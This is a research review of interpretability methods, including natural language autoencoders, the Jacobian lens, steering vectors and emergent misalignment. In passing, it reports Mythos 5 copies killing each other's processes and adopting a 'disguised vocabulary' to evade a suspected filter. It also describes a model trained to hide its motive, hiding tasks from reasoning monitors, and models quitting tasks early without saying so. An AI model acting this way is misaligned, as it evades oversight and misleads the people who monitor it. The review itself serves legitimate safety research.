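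Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that illegible reasoning was less common in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, though slightly more common than in Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 also does better than Mythos 5 on most tests, so reasoning doesn't have to become less readable as models improve.

Anthropic's later announcements concern the models' writing more generally. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as clearer writers than the previous generation, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than their predecessors. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because Mythos 5 could write an ordinary reply straight after a page of shorthand.

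### Shorthand or new concepts?

Anthropic published part of an extreme example from the card puzzle. It is a dense mix of card symbols, arrows, hyphens and skulls, but much of it makes sense as notes on a solitaire game like FreeCell, in which players can set cards aside in a few storage spaces. The table gives likely meanings for some fragments.

| Fragment | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| {6♠ 9♥}+1 | The six of spades and nine of hearts are in storage, with one space left |
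| {6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL | The four of clubs has joined them, and storage is full |
| 9♥-drains-to-10♠ | The nine of hearts leaves storage for the ten of spades |
| 8♥→CELL-✗-FULL | The eight of hearts can't go into storage, which is full |
| chunk-cap-=-1 | The player can move only one card at a time |
| 💀 | This plan fails |

These readings are inferences from the context, but they are consistent with each other. The moves put red cards on black cards one rank higher, or black on red, as solitaire requires. In FreeCell, a player with no empty column can move one more card at once than there are free storage spaces. This matches the notes, which give a limit of one card where they list storage as full. The passage therefore records ordinary facts about a game in very few characters.

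A few of the model's terms do more than shorten ordinary wording. A "window" seems to be the period during which a card occupies a storage space, a "rotator" a space that several cards use in turn, and the "triangle" three cards that compete for the same space. The model may have coined these names because the situations kept coming up, much as chess players came to speak of forks and pins. Giving a short name to a recurring situation is one way to form a concept, so these terms can be both compressed wording and new concepts, but anyone who knows the game can learn them.

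Words from other languages are easier to explain. The card puzzle passage includes the German word "verdammt" ("damn"). In another transcript, Mythos 5 put the Chinese word for "prove" into an English sentence about a backup file, where it fits the grammar and the meaning. Anthropic had also seen unexpected language switching in earlier models.

The blog post *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* also favours compression over a new language, partly because the model returns to intelligible language when it presents its findings. The post mentions the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that a private language is impossible. His argument concerned words for sensations that only the speaker could know about, whereas the shorthand describes cards that anyone could look at. The return to ordinary language is less decisive, because a step on the way to the result might have no good translation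 even if the model can state the result in words people understand.

Researchers could test this by stopping the model partway through a puzzle, replacing its shorthand with a plain English paraphrase, and letting it continue. If it still solved as many puzzles, the paraphrase would contain everything that mattered for solving them. If it did worse, the shorthand might carry something that the paraphrase lost, or the model might just be less used to continuing from English. Researchers would also need to try deleting the shorthand. If that made no difference, the shorthand wasn't helping the model, and we would learn little from its meaning about how the model solves the puzzle.

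Models can also use odd wording as a deliberate disguise. In one faulty test setup, Anthropic accidentally had several copies of Mythos 5 working on mathematics problems in the same folder, and they began to shut down one another's processes. Some of them wrongly concluded that a filter was reacting to keywords in their reasoning, and decided to express ordinary ideas in what they called a "disguised vocabulary". There is little sign that the illegible reasoning in training was meant as a disguise. In a test of whether models can hide a secret task from a monitor that reads their reasoning, Mythos 5 generally did worse than Mythos Preview.

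### Glitch tokens

An older case shows that a strange response can come from a missing concept. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that some of OpenAI's models couldn't repeat certain tokens in their own vocabulary. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, a model might answer "distribute", and other such tokens led to evasions or insults. The usual explanation is that developers had built the vocabulary from text in which these strings were common, then trained the models on text in which they hardly appeared. Training therefore barely adjusted the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, and the models never learned to use them. Someone who saw only the answers might have supposed that the models linked the username with distribution. In the goblin case, by contrast, training had encouraged the words too much.

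### What outputs leave open

Researchers can learn a lot about where a model's habit comes from by studying its outputs. OpenAI traced the goblins to a particular reward by comparing settings, releases and scores, and published no measurements of activations. But different internal categories can produce the same outputs, and a model can make distinctions that never appear in its replies.

Anthropic reports examples of this in Mythos 5. The model was sometimes polite to users while its activations indicated that it regarded them as abusive. It also stopped some tasks early for what looked internally like fatigue or a shortage of tokens, without mentioning either. Grouping conversations by the tone of the replies would put abusive users together with pleasant ones, even though the model distinguished them.

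For the same reason, the disappearance of an odd output doesn't show that the category behind it is gone. If OpenAI's filter stops a future model from mentioning goblins and raccoons, the model may still treat the words as a group, but the easiest way to notice this would be gone.

A model can represent something without acting on it, so finding a representation inside a model doesn't by itself show that it affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) discusses a scale from 1 to 10 that Anthropic uses to rate internal states in Mythos 5.2. A score of 1 means that the state is absent, 2 to 5 that the evidence is weak or the state isn't connected to anything the model does, and 6 or more that it is connected to a concrete choice. For awareness of being tested, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6. cheema objects that the scale doesn't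 measure how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

When Anthropic used steering to reduce Mythos 5's awareness of being tested, the model's behaviour didn't change dramatically. Anthropic also found that different ways of measuring this awareness gave different results, partly because the measurements were noisy and biased, but also because "evaluation awareness" covers several things. A developer who looks for one familiar category inside a model may find several partly related states, and then has to decide which of them the human words describe.

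## Translating internal states into human words

When a probe scores no better than chance, or researchers leave a sparse autoencoder's feature unlabeled, they have a sign that human categories may not fit. A tool that translates activations into English gives no such sign, because it always returns words. If a model treated goblins and pigeons as one kind of thing, the tool would still produce a description, and readers would have to judge whether it fit the group, came close or missed it entirely. If models' concepts differ from ours, the mismatch is therefore hardest to detect with translation. Translation is also the most convenient method when it works, because researchers don't have to read neuron labels one by one.

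Anthropic published two such tools in 2026. One writes several sentences about an activation, and the other lists single words.

### From activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the first tool. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model being studied. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor predicts the original activation from that text alone. Nobody knows in advance what an activation means, so there are no correct translations to train on. Training instead rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor's prediction is close to the original.

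To read an activation, the researchers put it into the verbalizer's prompt where a word's embedding would normally go, and ask for an explanation. The verbalizer writes four or five short snippets. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, then processes the snippets. A learned formula converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

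A fresh copy of the model has not been trained to read an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense about it. The researchers therefore start with examples. They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there in order to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new explanations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from Claude.

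During training, only the examples and the penalty favour readable English. In some early runs without Claude's guesses, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from activation to reconstruction) / (average squared distance from activation to the overall average).

Suppose the only two activations are (4, 0), for a passage about dogs, and (0, 4), for one about recipes. Their average is (2, 2), and the squared distance from each to the average is 2² + 2² = 8. If the reconstructor returns (3, 1) and (1, 3), the squared error is 1² + 1² = 2 each time, and the FVE is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Returning (2, 2) every time would give an FVE of 0. An NLA typically reaches an FVE between 0.3 and 0.4 with Claude's guesses alone, and full training brought the NLAs for three Claude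 models to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### What the explanations uncovered

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA explanations kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples.

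Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement accompanying the paper, reports a more demanding test. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented research about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The research listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to satisfy most of them while concealing its motive. A second model, acting as an auditor, had to find the single motive behind these habits. Without seeing any training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts when it had a natural language autoencoder, compared with less than 3% when it didn't, even with other interpretability tools.

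NLAs for a later layer often mentioned individual habits but not reward models. Having an NLA also didn't significantly help the auditor find more of the habits. The NLA's advantage disappeared when the auditor could search the collection of text that contained the invented research.

Also, the motive in the audit could be expressed in English, because the model had learned it from English documents. The NLA's training text didn't include those documents, but the NLA began as a copy of a model that had been trained on them. The NLA's success shows that an NLA can reveal a familiar idea that a model doesn't disclose. The audit didn't test how an NLA would handle an idea that nobody has written about.

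Tests with secret words help answer the usual objection to natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which is that their explanations of a model's activations may just rewrite the surrounding text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) covers twelve models trained to hint at a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. It reports that the explanations included the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions. An NLA can't copy a word that never appears, although it might have guessed "moon" from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues gave NLAs the difference between the activations of an altered model and those of the original. This should cancel much of what both models take from the text, and the explanations still revealed the secret word for most of the models.

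### Statements that aren't true

NLA explanations contain many false statements. While Opus 4.6 was working on a rhyme about a carrot, an NLA explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another explanation, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations of a model's internal states were right more often about a passage's theme than about its details, and that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore reads the explanations for recurring themes and tries to confirm what it finds by other methods. A false statement about what the model believes or intends is much harder to catch than a false quotation, because readers can't check it against the text.

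In August 2026, researchers tested how much an NLA's statements depend on Claude's initial guesses. They used Anthropic's code to train several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and varied only Claude's guesses.

They first ended every guess with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", borrowing from the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer copied the sentence until reinforcement learning began, then dropped it completely within 100 of the 780 steps. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city. Both results are reassuring. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so words that didn't help the reconstructor took up space that more useful words could fill.

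For the third experiment, Claude had to work out what mattered in each passage and then write something related but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, it wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained one NLA on these falsehoods and another on Claude's normal guesses, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims each made about 1,000 new passages. They called a claim that was true of the passage "plausible" rather than "true" because it might not describe what the model was computing.

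| | Started from normal guesses | Started from false guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA almost caught up with the normal one in FVE, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. In the normal NLA, reinforcement learning raised FVE but made the claims less plausible.

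Both NLAs conveyed the general topic. One passage about exercise broke off mid-word, after "exer". The normal NLA described it as "exercise kinesiotherapy rehabilitation marketing", and the other as a book on designing exercise programmes. Both gave the correct last token but invented nearly all the details.

The study covers one fairly small and dated model and used 20,000 training documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did much better. In its explanations, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about a particular person or thing and 24% of claims about a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, and that explanations became more useful on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small. The decline in Qwen may therefore be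 due to small model size or short training.

Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond this experiment. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an evaluation in which reinforcement learning raised FVE while the explanations' success at revealing implanted behaviours fell or fluctuated. The NLA for Opus 4.6 also had an FVE of only 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA. FVE scores for different models aren't strictly comparable, and a higher score clearly doesn't mean that an NLA's statements are more truthful.

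### How false words can carry information

In the example with two activations, suppose the verbalizer writes "This passage is about recipes" for the dog passage and "This passage is about dogs" for the recipe passage. Because the reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer, it can learn to turn "recipes" into (4, 0) and "dogs" into (0, 4). Both descriptions are then false, but the FVE is 1, the highest possible score. A reconstructor that used the words' ordinary meanings would return the wrong activation for each passage, with a squared error of 4² + 4² = 32 and an FVE of 1 − 32/8 = −3.

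The researchers suggest two explanations for the high score of Qwen's NLA, which didn't simply swap topics like this. First, a few true words may account for most of the score. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods, and earlier research found that the part of an explanation about the last token matters by far the most for reconstruction. An NLA trained on that part alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the passage in ways that the reconstructor can learn, much as a student model can acquire a preference for owls from lists of numbers.

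Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction only requires a text to identify an activation, not to describe it. Similarly, a library's shelf mark leads to exactly one book but may tell the reader nothing about its contents. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a method much like natural language autoencoders, found that explanations were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

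Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the exact wording doesn't seem to carry much hidden information. But these tests can't detect false content that the reconstructor has learned to interpret. If it had learned to decode the false statement "This passage is about recipes" as "dogs", a French translation of that statement would be just as useful to it.

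Changing the content is more informative. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But deleting false claims related to the passage hurt more than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that some false claims helped reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures how much worse the reconstruction gets when a claim is reversed, and warns that reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false. Researchers could also replace false claims with true ones. If the reconstruction got worse, the reconstructor must have been using the false claims as a code.

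### Testing words by changing them

A rhyming experiment gives better evidence that some words in the NLA's explanations mean what they appear to mean. At the end of the first line of the carrot rhyme, the NLA's explanation suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. Under a code like the one with dogs and recipes, changing "dogs" to "recipes" in an explanation would push the model towards dogs.

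A second experiment shows how much such a test can leave open. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured what the model believed about its situation. (The model's original preference for even numbers was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.)

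Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the model's choice but question the word "believed", because a record of the instructions, or a leaning towards certain answers, would have responded to the change in the same way. They make a similar objection about awareness of being tested. According to Anthropic, explanations showed signs of such awareness in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had allowed it to train on. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic tended to reduce these signs. But the state behind them might track artificial wording or the format of a benchmark, which realistic rewriting also changes. An NLA may detect a real difference between tests and conversations but describe it with a human term that implies too much.

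### Words that a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) translates activations into words without a second model that could learn a code. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) calculate how a tiny change to an activation would affect the model's output, both at that point and later in the text. The effect in any one passage depends heavily on context, so they average it over 1,000 passages to find the words that the activation tends to make the model produce.

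For each layer, the average is a matrix J (a Jacobian, which records how much each number in the final activation changes with each number in the earlier one). The lens scores every token in the vocabulary at once:

token scores = W × norm(J × h).

Here h is the activation, norm rescales the result, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores. Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer, and its score reflects how far the activation points in that direction.

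One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the predicted answer in 70% of two-step questions. In these cases, the word is a good name for something the model uses. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in the Haiku model with the hidden motive, even on prompts unrelated to either, which matches the NLA's result for that model.

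The lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so some word always comes first, even for an activation with no good translation. But its failures can be visible, whereas an NLA is trained to write English whatever the activation contains. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's top words are mostly noise, and even in later layers Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues sometimes couldn't make sense of them. They don't know whether the cause is noise in the method, concepts that no single token names, or real content that they failed to recognise. Only the last would suggest a concept foreign to people.

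### A tenth of the activation

At any one point, only about 25 of the word directions are typically active beyond what chance would produce. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues define the J-space as all the activations that can be made by adding up so few word directions. Without that limit, nearly any activation would qualify, because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers. The J-space's share of the variance in real activations differs between layers but never exceeds 10%, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

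The part of a concept's representation that lies inside the J-space is small, but it has a large influence on what the model says. The researchers split Sonnet 4.5's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, which held about 6 to 7% of the variance, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and replaced its representation with that of another. Swapping only the part inside the J-space moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

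To see how the model manages without these words, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, so that they wouldn't just be blocking its answer. Sonnet 4.5 could still write fluently, judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But when they removed the directions from the widest range of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell to near zero. It also became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Its performance at mathematics dropped much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

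### What lies outside

Variance measures how much the numbers in an activation change. A concept's effect on the model can be much larger or smaller than those changes suggest, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that people lack words for the other 90% of a model's concepts.

Much of what lies outside the J-space also concerns familiar things. When a question required the model to think of China without naming it, most of the activation pattern for China was outside the J-space. Sonnet 4.5's handling of line breaks shows how this can happen. When it continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from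 46 to 65. The model had the line length in both cases, but put it into words only when it needed to report it or calculate with it.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to look for other concepts outside human vocabulary. In any layer, at most about 15% of features were closely tied to a few words and did more than trigger the next token. Features with no such tie included one for the variable in a programming loop that counts down, one for the first digit of a page range in a citation, and one for section headings in academic papers. People seldom need words for these groupings, but they can understand them immediately.

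This inventory has the same gaps as other surveys based on sparse autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry about NLAs, that some information may be "unverbalizable". A model might be unable to put a hidden trigger for bad behaviour into words, even though other tools can detect it. The space outside the J-space could therefore contain concepts that people lack, but we can't estimate how many from the 10% figure.

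### Concepts without a word of their own

A lens with one direction per token has trouble with ordinary words and phrases that span several tokens. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black", while "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The lens also produces a list of tokens without showing how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to a fact about spiders or to a story about eight people running from a spider.

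Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried two extensions, the template lens and the oracle lens. For the template lens, Claude wrote passages that led up to each of about 12,700 common words without using them. The researchers then averaged the model's activations at the end of each passage, which gave them directions for longer words. When they replaced the "Tchaikovsky" direction with the "Beethoven" one, the model called the composer of *Swan Lake* German. The oracle lens uses a second model to propose whole phrases. At the sign-off of an email in a blackmail test, it produced "personal leverage over him". It resembles an NLA, but its reconstructor learns what phrases mean beforehand and then stays fixed, which leaves much less room for a code in which "recipes" means dogs.

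*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes another approach, which uses the text to complete the first token into candidate phrases, then scores each phrase against the activation. All these methods extend the range of human expressions that a tool can return, but none directly helps with a concept that has no human expression.

A concept that has no human word might still show up in the J-lens as words for its members. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the first animal in a list, "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it was full of animal names, including many the model hadn't yet read. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues think the model represents the category through the words for its members. If a model had a concept that covered goblins, raccoons and pigeons, the lens might list all three, and the reader would have to work out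 what they have in common.

This would work only if the members have names and people can see the connection. Gemma's trained word for answers that are probable under Gemini is a harder case, because nobody can recognise that property by reading. A lens applied to it might return "short", which is partly right, or words that look like noise. An NLA would probably write a fluent paragraph. Researchers could test whether the paragraph described the concept by asking people to use it to predict which new answers have the property. FVE can't replace this test, because it measures only what the reconstructor has learned from the words.

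## Steering and training models whose categories differ from ours

A wrong label for a model's internal state misleads people who read it. Developers who use that label to control the model may change behaviour they meant to leave alone. They write instructions, label training examples and design rewards using human categories, but the model responds according to its own. For example, OpenAI's reward for a playful personality encouraged the model to mention goblins.

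*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) describes when a model's categories fit a person's. Suppose a person translates the model's input into human terms and works out the answer, then translates the model's own answer into human terms. The model is interpretable to that person if the two results always match, and partly interpretable if they match only for some inputs. Developers can apply the same idea to control by predicting what an instruction or a training example will change, then checking what else changed. A failed prediction may mean that the model has a different concept or that the developers' method was poor.

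### What a steering vector picks up

Researchers usually build a steering vector from pairs of contrasting examples. Braun used questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. To get a vector for impatience, Braun ran each question through Llama 2-7B-Chat twice, once with each answer filled in, and recorded the activation at the answer in layer 13 of 32. The vector s is the average difference over n questions:

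s = (1/n) × Σ (activation with impatient answer − activation with patient answer).

Braun used 250 questions for each vector. Adding the vector s to the model's activations should make the model choose the smaller, earlier reward more often on new questions.

The average includes every difference between the two sets of examples, including any the researcher didn't intend. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, the first for how formal a text is and the second for how much it concerns law.

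| | About law | About cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Informal | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |

A researcher who wants a vector for formality collects ten formal texts, nine about law and one about cooking, and ten informal texts, nine about cooking and one about law. In each pair of coordinates, the first is formality and the second is topic, with cooking at 0 and law at 2. The formal texts average (2, 1.8) and the informal texts average (0, 0.2), so subtracting the informal average from the formal one gives the vector (2, 1.6). Adding it to an informal recipe at (0, 0) makes the recipe formal but also moves it most of the way towards law. If each set had equal numbers of legal and cooking texts, the vector would be (2, 0).

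Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, produced this fault deliberately. They built vectors for ten concepts, first from examples with a natural mix of topics, then from sets of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The vectors from the skewed sets pointed largely in the direction of the unwanted topic (a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 means the same direction), and their steering score was 46% lower. Removing the topic's direction restored the score. The researchers' own method keeps only directions along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. With the skewed sets, it retained 88% of its original score without the researchers specifying which topic to remove.

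Better examples wouldn't help if the model itself connected formality with law. Suppose that in the table above, making any text formal also added 1 to the second number. The formal texts would be at (2, 3) and (2, 1), and even balanced examples would give the vector (2, 1). To tell whether a side effect comes from the examples or from the model's own concept, researchers need to check whether it persists when they balance the examples and build the vector in other ways.

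### When steering goes the wrong way

Across Braun's 36 sets of questions, steering made the desired answer less likely in about a third of cases, ranging from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. These failures were more common when the training examples disagreed in direction and when the two kinds of answer were poorly separated along the steering vector. Braun measured separation as the distance between the two groups' averages divided by their typical spread. If the averages are 2 apart, a spread of 0.5 gives a score of 4 and little overlap, while a spread of 2 gives a score of 1 and heavy overlap.

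Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. But none of the seven was clearly best, and they mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours, so better prompts are unlikely to fix the problem.

If a single direction fits the unreliable behaviours badly, as Braun believes, the model may represent what people call one behaviour as several things, or as one thing along a curve. The results don't show which. Braun also found that trained classifiers could separate the two kinds of answer even where steering was unreliable. This is weak evidence that the model had a clear distinction that the average missed, because the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on. Each activation has 4,096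 numbers, and with that many, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of this size, including random ones. The results also come from one model released in 2023 and from single-token answers.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) classifies failures in a different set of steering tests. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90% of failures, the prompt's activation pointed away from the concept's direction. The paper interprets this as the model not encoding the concept for that prompt. But the model might encode it in a form that the vector doesn't capture, as Othello-GPT did with black and white discs.

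Even successful steering usually changes other behaviours. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied 67 behaviours in three open models. In each model, they found significant side effects in 33 to 50% of the behaviour pairs they tested. The typical effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Side effects were not always symmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

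The written definitions of the behaviours barely predicted which ones would change together (correlations of 0.07 to 0.10). A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in side effects. Initiative and detailed explanation tended to rise together while brevity fell, or the reverse. When Ong and colleagues rated the models' ordinary answers, however, the main pattern explained only about 9 to 10% of the variation. The side effects look like the result of a broad concept of elaborateness that the model uses where people see several distinct qualities, but the models could evidently vary these qualities separately. The steering vectors may have been too crude to separate them.

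*SteeringSafety* (2025) gives another reason to suspect the method. Of two ways of steering Llama 3.1 8B away from one type of hallucination, one reduced a second type and the other made it worse. The model was the same in both cases, so its concepts alone can't explain the difference.

### Steering against plain prompting

If a model had no good equivalent for a human word, asking for that thing in a prompt should fail too. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting with steering on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Another language model gave each answer from 0 to 2 points for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

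score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero for any rating makes the whole score zero. A vector that makes a model mention baseball in every sentence therefore scores zero if the model stops answering the question.

Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.239 for vectors built from differences of averages and 0.165 for features from sparse autoencoders. The difference vectors were still among the best tools for recognising the same concepts in text, so a direction can detect a concept well without being good at producing it.

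Steering did poorly partly because of the labels. The 500 concepts came from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues say often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled features with the tags that people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these features worked about as well as AxBench's LoRA training, though still not as well as prompting. They kept only the features that best matched a tag, so the result applies to well-labelled features and doesn't show how a typical feature behaves.

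The effect of steering also depends on where and how strongly it is applied. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They trained a method to imitate the effect of a prompt by setting the strength separately for each token and intervening at every layer. The table gives AxBench scores for this method and some earlier ones, using concepts from layer 20 of each model.

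| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Steering that imitates prompting | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The new method did less well with instructions about format. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of these when they were in the prompt, and at most 71.9% when Heyman and Vandeputte steered it instead. They think a single direction can't capture what the prompt does in these cases.

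Prompting still looks better than steering when we account for side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on 15 measures that also cover knowledge, mathematics and safety. In both models tested, every steering method that expressed a concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage to the model's other behavior.

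Other comparisons favour steering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed 24 papers and found that methods that act on a model's representations beat prompting in 75% of cases. The comparisons may disagree partly because they test different kinds of concept. AxBench mostly tests specific subject matter. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at making a model imitate public figures. (Steering also cut the answers' coherence from about 88 to 49.3.) Xenos and colleagues' method lost to prompting on AxBench, but in Gemma 2 9B it beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion.

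Prompting's success suggests that these models can connect many human words to something they can act on, and that many steering failures come from the steering vectors. It is weaker evidence that the models' concepts match human ones, because developers train models to follow instructions. AxBench's judge is also a language model, so it might accept the same odd examples of a concept that the steered model produces.

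### From insecure code to bad character

Training on a narrow set of examples can also change a model's behavior far outside them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, or trained them further, on programs with security flaws, and the models also began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that this effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course. The code alone therefore can't explain the change, and what it implied about the writer's intentions seems to have mattered.

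*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises the follow-up work, in which other researchers got similar results by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. Models trained on different subjects shifted in nearly the same direction in activation space. Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after training, and found a "toxic persona" feature that predicted and controlled the misalignment.

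The persona seems to exist before the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct shared by four unrelated subjects. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples, the model was broadly misaligned in 27.7% of tests. Removing these directions from its activations throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of tests.

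They also tested whether the wider changes were a by-product of adjusting the model's parameters. If so, blocking adjustments along the persona directions should have reduced misalignment. It made almost no difference, and misalignment stayed at 26.6%. Learning from the bad examples apparently required the model to represent the persona, which fits the idea that it interpreted them as the work of a certain kind of character.

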